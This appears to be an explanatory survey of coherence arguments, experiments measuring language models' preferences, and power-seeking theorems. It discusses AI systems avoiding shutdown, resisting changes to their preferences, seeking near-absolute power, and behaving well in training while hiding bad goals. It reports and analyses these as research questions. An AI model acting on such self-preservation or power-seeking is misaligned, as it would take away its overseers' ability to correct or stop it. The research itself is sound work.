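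A vulnerability harms an AI only if someone discovers it and has the goods needed to exploit it through trade. Coherent preferences also offer little protection against an opponent who can lie, use force or draw on better information. An AI that trades shares might gain more from learning about the stock market than from removing a cycle in its preferences. Some repairs also look like losses to the agent that makes them. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which its maker regards as paying for something worse.

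Full coherence also takes too much computation when an agent must distinguish among very many possible situations. Yudkowsky agrees but argues that people may be unable to spot a powerful AI's mistakes, so it could look coherent to them. This is plausible when someone is trying to exploit the AI with a money pump, but less convincing as a basis for forecasts, because someone who can't detect an AI's inconsistencies also can't tell when they will affect its behavior.

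### A utility function for any behavior

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might predict nothing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behavior whatsoever maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can define its utility over whole histories of the world:

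u(history) = 1 if the creature always does what it would in fact do, and 0 otherwise

The creature maximizes this function perfectly, but it doesn't gather resources and won't stop anyone from switching it off. If we allow utility functions of this kind, the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility has no restrictiveness, in the sense used earlier for economic models.

The same trick explains away every sure loss. Alice loses three apples through her trades, but perhaps she wanted to make exactly those trades in that order. Grace gives a more ordinary example, in which a traveler pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up where they started with less money, but the airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

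The natural reply is to specify what the agent cares about. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who, by assumption, cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the transplant implies that he values a life at $1 million or more, while turning down the machine implies that he values one at no more than about $33,000. If he bought the machine instead of the transplant, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left. Given his goal, these choices are definitely a mistake, and a prediction that a competent administrator will avoid them could turn out to be false.

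Utilities over outcomes and resources therefore constrain behavior, but the constraint comes from an additional assumption about what the agent values. Shah agrees that the argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but he objects that this assumes the agent has goals, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

There is some reason to assume that a capable AI will become an expected-utility maximizer. Developers often reward AI systems for results, such as winning a game or fixing a program, and a system that wastes moves going in circles will score badly. But this evidence comes from how people train AI and doesn't depend on any theorem about expected utility.

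*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers another answer to Shah, which is that an agent will seem goal-directed whenever modeling it as a maximizer is useful. The twitching creature's utility function isn't useful, because nobody could write it down without already knowing every twitch. A useful function has to be simpler than the behavior it predicts, and no theorem guarantees that an AI will have such a function.

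### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behavior, but argues that it can make some behavior more likely. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off. Similarly, an AI with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, even if some strange utility function fits everything it has done so far.

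In another example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to evening visits only. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the assistant prefers more access and more money, it has a reason to weigh them consistently. Grace expects this change to leave the assistant's aims much the same and make it pursue them more effectively. It is unlikely to come to value that exact series of purchases for its own sake.

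Even if the agent doesn't make the repair itself, developers could retrain it, or more coherent systems could replace it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to change on its own. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent must regard the loss as a reason to change. The gym assistant might fail the last condition if it approves of each purchase separately and concludes that the total must be fine.

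Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can be weak. The experiments on money pumps and markets suggest that people correct an inconsistency mainly when it causes them a quick and obvious loss. Developers can give an AI such quick, obvious feedback millions of times, but only for the situations they include in training.

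Richard Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. He compares utility to the health points of a video-game character, who dies when they reach zero. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a real measure like that would be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver. Similarly, a utility function could predict an AI's choices without explaining how training produced them.

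In the comments on Grace's post, Grace and Shah largely agreed that coherence can turn an agent with weak or occasional goals into one that pursues them consistently. Coherence can't give goals to a system that has none, however intelligent. Shah questioned whether GPT-3, then the leading language model, cared about anything.

The remaining empirical claim is that AI systems will develop preferences about outcomes that stay much the same across situations, and that training, self-correction or competition will remove most of the conflicts among those preferences. Bales expects the pressure to remove conflicts to be strongest in situations that an AI is likely to meet often, especially where others might exploit it. If the claim is true of a particular system, researchers should be able to fit a simple utility function to some of its choices and use it to predict the rest.

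## Are language models coherent, and does their coherence predict what they do?

Researchers have begun to run this test on language models, and to check whether the models' choices obey the axioms in the first place.

### Budgets and money pumps

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on the kind of budget problem economists give to people. The model made 25 decisions in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in similar experiments.

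A model could get such a score by following a very simple rule. If it always spent half its budget on each of two goods, it would score exactly 1, whatever the prices. Andrews accepts that the test was powerful enough for its purpose, but points out that it used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Adding goods and budgets would give a model more chances to choose inconsistently, and a language model can answer thousands of such questions for little money.

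According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its purchases substantially less consistent with the generalized axiom.

Outside budget problems, models have been easier to exploit. In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used models' inconsistent probabilities to construct sets of bets that guaranteed a loss, and used their circular preferences to construct money pumps. They also proposed correcting a model's answers afterwards to remove the inconsistency.

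### Preferences over 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because the order can affect the choice.

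They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for noise. In this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

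Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental preferences, in which a model values one situation because it is likely to lead to another. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones. In larger models, the value of a starting situation depended more on where it was likely to lead. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models were not just attaching a fixed value to each description.

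These results are good evidence that capable models give more coherent answers, at least to questions of this type. The evidence on completeness is weaker, because completeness was measured by how decisively a model chose when the only permitted answers were the two options. A person who could not compare a Fabergé egg with her wedding album would also have to name one of them under that rule.

Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed. How much these results matter depends on whether the fitted utilities guide anything besides answers to such questions.

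### Small improvements to an option

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a ladder of seven versions for each, from least to most desirable. A ladder about a forest, for example, might run from a promise to study logging there to a permanent ban. They kept 100 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recognize.

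The models then compared each version with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against a given statement if the model chose each better version at least as often as any worse one. When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but on average ladders passed against unrelated statements in only 59.5% of cases.

| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
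|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

In some failures, the model's preferences form a circle, which a money pump could exploit. For example, a model might prefer version 5 to version 4, but usually choose version 4 over some statement and that statement over version 5. A milder failure would be to choose version 4 over the statement in 95% of trials and version 5 over it in 90%, because the model still prefers both versions to the statement. The models usually chose decisively, so the failures do not look like the indecision of an agent with incomplete preferences.

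Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning improved coherence at all three sizes, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. GLM-4.5, however, was less coherent with reasoning on.

The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it appears. A ladder fails if any one of its six steps is reversed. If each step had an independent 8.3% chance of reversal, 59.5% of ladders would pass. Neighboring versions are also close in value, whereas three outcomes picked from a list of 500 are usually far apart. A utility function may therefore describe a model's large preferences well but its small ones badly. Consistent with this, a formula using a version's position on its ladder predicted held-out choices much better than one with the positions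 shuffled.

The test can also be too easy to pass. A model that rejected all seven versions of an outcome would pass, because its choices never moved in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from one version to the next, so it may have scored well partly by ignoring the improvements.

Models failed most often on subjects that people disagree about. With reasoning on, they passed 89% of the time for outcomes about life and species, but only 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing the contradictions in their training text.

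### Reasoning, mood and the order of options

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) directly tested whether language models obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across several model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered at once. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, which the paper studied in detail, came close to maximizing the expected amount of money, with almost none of the probability distortion or loss aversion that prospect theory attributes to people.

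But the same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, as Ellsberg had observed in people. Prompts also easily changed its attitude to risk. After a fear-inducing one, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth far more on average than the sure sum. Emotional prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly, so the model could remain nearly as coherent while choosing very differently. A utility function fitted under one prompt may therefore be useless for predicting its choices under another.

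Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and risk. A typical choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models almost never violated transitivity or chose an investment that was worse on both measures.

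The models were less consistent about how strongly they preferred one option to another. Moving an investment within the list could change the value a model gave it, and so could adding a third investment that nobody should want. These effects seldom reversed a choice unless the two options were nearly equal in value.

All twelve models were risk-averse, unlike Tak and colleagues' Qwen3, possibly because Buchanan and Foster required an immediate answer of a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, which left no room to calculate averages. Risk aversion also varied between models from different companies. When Buchanan and Foster trained one model towards a chosen level of caution, its choices closely matched the target. Coherence therefore does not determine a model's attitude to risk, which its developer can set.

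### Do preferred outcomes lead to better work?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a fitted utility function predicts how well a model performs. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on seven models, with outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality, saving 60 giant pandas, or adopting a particular policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

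Next, they asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the reward, and the majority decided. There were 8,400 such comparisons.

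Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons on the same tasks to check that the quality of the work could change at all. The table leaves out ties, so 50% means no difference.

| First version | Second version | First version judged better | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for great effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
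| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause as the reward | No sponsor or reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred reward did not reliably improve any of the seven models' work on any of the four tasks. A request for effort reliably improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The request also led to measurably longer entries and rarer words, while the preferred reward had neither effect.

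Several simple explanations fail. Asking the models for effort produced better work, so they were not already doing their best. Larger differences in utility between rewards did not lead to larger differences in quality, so similarity between the rewards does not explain the result. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated reward. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made little difference.

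The confidence interval rules out a large average effect but not a small one. The data are compatible with a true rate of 53%, which would still be a far smaller effect than asking for effort has.

The experiment also depends on assumptions about what the models believe. An agent that wants to save lives has a reason to write a better essay only if it thinks that the sponsor might pay and that more effort would improve its chance of winning. A model that treats the competition as fiction could have strong preferences and still write the same essay for either reward. Asking the models for effort showed that they could write better, but developers train models to follow instructions, so it didn't show that they believed in the prize.

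The harmful causes are a closer comparison because they were also presented as rewards. They did change the models' work, so the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to a forbidden subject rather than trying to stop the sponsor from funding the cause.

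The result is strong evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes is not a list of goals it will work towards whenever it can. It is weaker evidence that models have no such goals. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. They also note that such preferences might affect behavior in other settings.

### Advice, persistence and games

In some settings, preferences do predict behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusal patterns. The effects of preferences on task performance were mixed or absent, which agrees with Zhou and Ackerman.

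Recommending a charity or refusing a request is a choice between options, much like the questions used to measure the preferences, whereas writing a better essay is a matter of degree. Mazeika and colleagues' results fall between these two cases. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

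This distinction doesn't explain every result. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when models work on a task that earns a donation, how long they persist depends on who receives it. Persistence is a form of effort, so rewards may matter more in a long task, where a model can give up, than in a single piece of writing.

Preferences measured by questionnaire are also poor predictors of how models play games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering standard questions than when playing, so predictions based on the questionnaire would overestimate their generosity.

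A good forecast also requires knowing what a model believes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Before deciding whether to accept each one, the model estimated its chance of success.

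The models' decisions were roughly what expected utility theory requires, given their estimates of their chances of success, but all of the models were overconfident. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to gain 60 cents from a contract, so it accepts, but if its true chance is 50%, it will gain nothing on average. GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures and made about zero profit over nine contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 remained overconfident but became more cautious, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers and making money.

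To do better, each model needed more accurate beliefs or, failing that, more caution, but it did not need to remove a contradiction in its preferences. The link between beliefs and decisions is also uncertain, because Yamin and colleagues (2026), whose work Andrews summarizes, found that the probabilities models state do not fully explain their choices in other decision tasks.

### Random and systematic errors

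If capable systems come to pursue goals consistently, their remaining mistakes should also become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two robots must deliver parcels to house number 10. One always goes to number 14, and the other goes to 6 and 14 equally often. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first robot's error is all bias, because it goes to the same wrong house every time. The second's is all variance, because its average destination is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second. Error-incoherence does not measure violations of the axioms.

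They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied more.

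This result may be compatible with the finding that reasoning makes choices more coherent, because Hägele and colleagues also found that giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget lets it correct some mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. As size increased, variance accounted for a smaller share of those errors on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Variance's share can rise even as behavior becomes less erratic overall, because bias can fall faster than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 1 while variance falls from 4 to 2, total error drops from 10 to 3, but the share from variance rises from 40% to 67%.

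The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is reasonable for tasks like theirs, which have a clear right answer, but they acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve where developers reward the wrong thing. Variance is sometimes easy to reduce. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers, though an agent can't average its attempts once it has deleted a file or sent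 a payment.

### Using the theorems to test and train models

Andrews proposes a use for representation theorems that doesn't require models to be coherent already. A developer could generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers, and calculate how far those answers are from satisfying the axioms. The result could serve as a test score or a penalty in training. Nobody would need to supply correct answers, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other.

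The simplest version uses Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem, which links incoherent probabilities to guaranteed losses. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. Someone could sell it two half-dollar bets, one on rain for 30 cents and one on no rain for 25 cents. Exactly one bet will pay out 50 cents, so the seller gains 5 cents whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of bets, which here is 0.05.

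For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the CCEI, so the shopper in the earlier example, who scored 0.8, has a penalty of 0.2. A third version, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can together explain how a model divides money among assets that pay off in different circumstances. Andrews knew of no study that had applied this kind of test to language models.

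Once a model's answers pass this test, no further test of the same answers can show that they are inconsistent, whereas a list of separate checks doesn't guarantee this. Andrews would give the model a fixed role within each set of questions, because an economist and a biotechnology expert may want different things. But different wordings of one problem should count as the same problem, so the test would penalize a model that changed its answer with the wording.

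Some evidence suggests that training can improve coherence. Chandak and colleagues (2025), whom Andrews cites, rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its probabilities also became more consistent, although they had not trained it for consistency. This is a small example of the pressure Grace described, in a case where incoherence directly lowers the reward. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes Andrews's proposal further by training models against an adversary that learns to find profitable bets.

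Coherence does not guarantee good aims or true beliefs, so Andrews would use these penalties alongside other training. The choice of axioms matters too. The Echenique–Saito test would penalize a model for avoiding unknown odds, as Qwen3 did in Tak and colleagues' study, though some users might want that caution. A model could also reduce its penalty without learning anything useful, for example by always splitting its budget equally between two goods when its user wanted only one.

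## Do power-seeking theorems predict how trained AI systems behave?

A coherent agent can have any goal, so coherence alone would not make an AI dangerous. The worry comes from a further claim, instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put in its standard form in 2012. Bostrom argued that certain means, such as resources and survival, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. For example, a robot built to fetch coffee and a robot built to sort mail will both fail if someone switches them off.

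### Shutdown and the permutations of a reward function

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known theorem of this kind. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the average value of

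R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient, and in the limit it cares only about its average reward over an endless run.

Suppose a perfectly patient cleaning robot can either shut down for good or enter a corridor. From the corridor it must go to the kitchen, the hall or the garage, where it stays forever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, and the robot's best policy is always to head for the state worth 4.

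| End state worth 4 | Number of arrangements | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Shut down |
| Kitchen | 6 | Stay on |
| Hall | 6 | Stay on |
| Garage | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is optimal in 18 of the 24 arrangements, or three quarters. We can prove this without listing them. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes it optimal for the robot to stay on and go to the kitchen. Swapping with the hall's or the garage's also makes staying on optimal, so each arrangement that favors shutdown corresponds to three that don't.

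Turner and colleagues conclude that staying on is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of the word. They consider every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, it is optimal for at least as many of these permutations as the alternative is. This definition weights every permutation equally, much as the no-free-lunch theorems weight every learning problem equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some permutations are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good reward functions.

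They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to collect future reward:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the most total reward the agent can get from s onward, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot has a power of 0.5 once it has shut down and 0.75 in the corridor, where it can still pick the best of three rooms.

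The general theorem applies when the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabeled. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so perfectly patient agents tend to avoid it whenever they could end up in several other states instead. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to run into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

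The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Alexander Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will gather resources at other agents' expense. Turner has agreed that the tendency to seek power might disappear if goals could depend on entire histories of the world, as the twitching creature's utility function does.

### Agents that do not maximize reward

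Real systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that makes an agent shut down can be permuted into n settings that make it stay on, and no two of these permutations ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings make the agent stay on as make it shut down, with n = 3 in the cleaning robot example.

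The theorem doesn't require the agent to be clever or even sensible. In one example, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the first option only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to the second option. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that picks shutdown whatever its settings, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere would not have changed where it ended up. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If the key is worth more, the algorithm will stay in the first room, and swapping the two rewards will make it leave.

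Turner and Tadepalli infer that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, and predict that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning (training by reward) will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. On this account, earlier agents seemed harmless because they could not learn the actions needed to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from their theorem to advanced trained agents as speculation. That step depends on different rewards producing different internal goals. Turner has also noted that a system that learns by imitating people isn't retargetable in this way, which matters for language models because they begin by imitating text.

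### Goals learned in training

A trained agent may pursue something other than the reward its developers specified. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both consistent with its training.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the counting argument to all the goals that fit an agent's training. They suppose that the agent enters a situation unlike any it saw in training and can either shut down or continue. Rewards for states the agent never visited have no effect on its behavior in training, so rearranging them produces other goals that fit the training equally well.

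In their model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. Suppose it reaches such a state after three steps and stays there, with γ at 0.9. The discounted visits add up to

0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 8.1

so a reward there is worth about eight times as much as the same reward for shutting down. If shutdown is nevertheless the best choice, its reward must be much larger than the other state's, and swapping the two makes the agent stay on. With n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For 99 states, that is 99%.

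A high discount rate is essential because at γ = 0.5 the visits add up to only 0.5, so the swap might not change the decision. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from all those that fit.

This last assumption is the least plausible. It implies that the training data can't help predict how the agent will value new states, as when every labeling of the island's berries was equally likely. Neural networks don't generalize that way. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was simple and matched a pattern in the training levels. A goal picked at random would probably have sent the agent somewhere arbitrary. A defender could reply that simple goals often require an agent to keep running too, since an agent can't reach the end of a level after shutting down. That may be true,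 but it is a claim about which goals training favors and doesn't rely on the counting argument.

### Turner's reassessment

In an online discussion of the early theorems, Richard Ngo told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He argued that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have us born with vast amounts of knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. He added that we don't need to know the optimal way to play the strategy game StarCraft to be sure that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, won't take over the world.

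Turner at first defended the approach as a simplification that later work could make more realistic, but later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been "a serious error". Turner also came to think that the first paper was wrong to treat reward as the thing a trained agent tries to get. A training algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust a network, and the resulting agent may pursue reward, something that accompanied reward in training, or nothing in particular.

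Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan with internally represented goals. Applying this narrower claim to a given system requires first showing that the system plans this way.

### Thorstad's objections

Even an agent that would benefit from power may not seek much of it. The philosopher David Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, because things like fairness and other people's welfare also matter. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown does not establish that claim.

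That is correct, and Turner and colleagues do not claim to have proved the stronger conclusion. Shutdown avoidance would still be a serious problem on its own, because switching a system off is the last resort when other safeguards fail. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith supports the stronger conclusion without a theorem. He argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a system that plans in pursuit of bad ones will have reasons to seek it. But he takes seriously the possibility that developers could train this tendency away, because they would be deliberately working against it, unlike evolution.

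Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting method with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent does nothing there but count sheep, and it can never leave. If our cleaning robot had 100 such states instead of one shutdown state, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 100 of every 103 arrangements, and by the same reasoning most robots would choose to go there.

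If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of states is a poor predictor of what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

A defender's best answer is to count only differences that goals are likely to concern. Most goals people give machines are about the outside world, and every state in Dreamland leaves the outside world the same. For such goals, Dreamland is as bad as shutdown, and staying on still offers more. The conclusion then holds in many cases, but only with an added assumption about what agents care about.

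Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent from facts about permutations. A person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most permutations of that person's values would favor one of the crimes, but this doesn't make a crime likely. Upbringing and moral understanding shaped those values, and adding more crimes to the options would not change them. Similarly, an AI's values are not drawn at random, because developers choose what to reward.

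The best reply is that developers can only reward behavior they observe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with bad goals would behave well for as long as it expected people to penalize misbehavior. Training would then reward the good behavior and strengthen the bad goals behind it, and the system might seek power openly only after its release. Careful developers could fail this way, but how likely that is depends on facts about training that no power-seeking theorem covers.

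A related complaint is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Only part of this complaint applies to Turner and Tadepalli's version, which covers many kinds of decision-making, including sophisticated ones. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence of how it would act, because a system can know that an action is wrong and take it anyway.

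### When more power predicts a choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly answers Thorstad with a more general model, which doesn't assume that goals take the form of rewards added up over time. In this model, an agent has more power if its future choices allow it to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but doubts the argument that every capable agent must. Tarsney also treats the agent's utility function as random, with every outcome equally likely to have a high value and every pattern of values possible.

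If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Staying on usually meets this condition, because an agent that stays on can still choose to do nothing. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is certain to prefer it and will accept a small risk to get it. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it helped with every possible goal.

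In most real choices, an agent gains some possibilities and loses others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options in a way that predicts what random agents choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option 1 lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8.3% each.

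| Agent's values | Chance of a good outcome with option 1 | Chance of a good outcome with option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is terrible, the rest are good | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good, the rest are worthless | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please picks option 1 because it protects against the single disaster, while one that is hard to please picks option 2. Neither option gives the agent more power in a sense that would predict its choice, so a forecaster must know something about the agent's values.

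The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Every expected-utility maximizer values absolute power at least as much as any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Whether an agent tries to gain it depends on the chance of success and how much the agent values its alternative. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt is worth 0, and living quietly is worth 0.5. The agent should try if its chance of success is above 50%. If living quietly is worth 0.95, that threshold rises to 95%.

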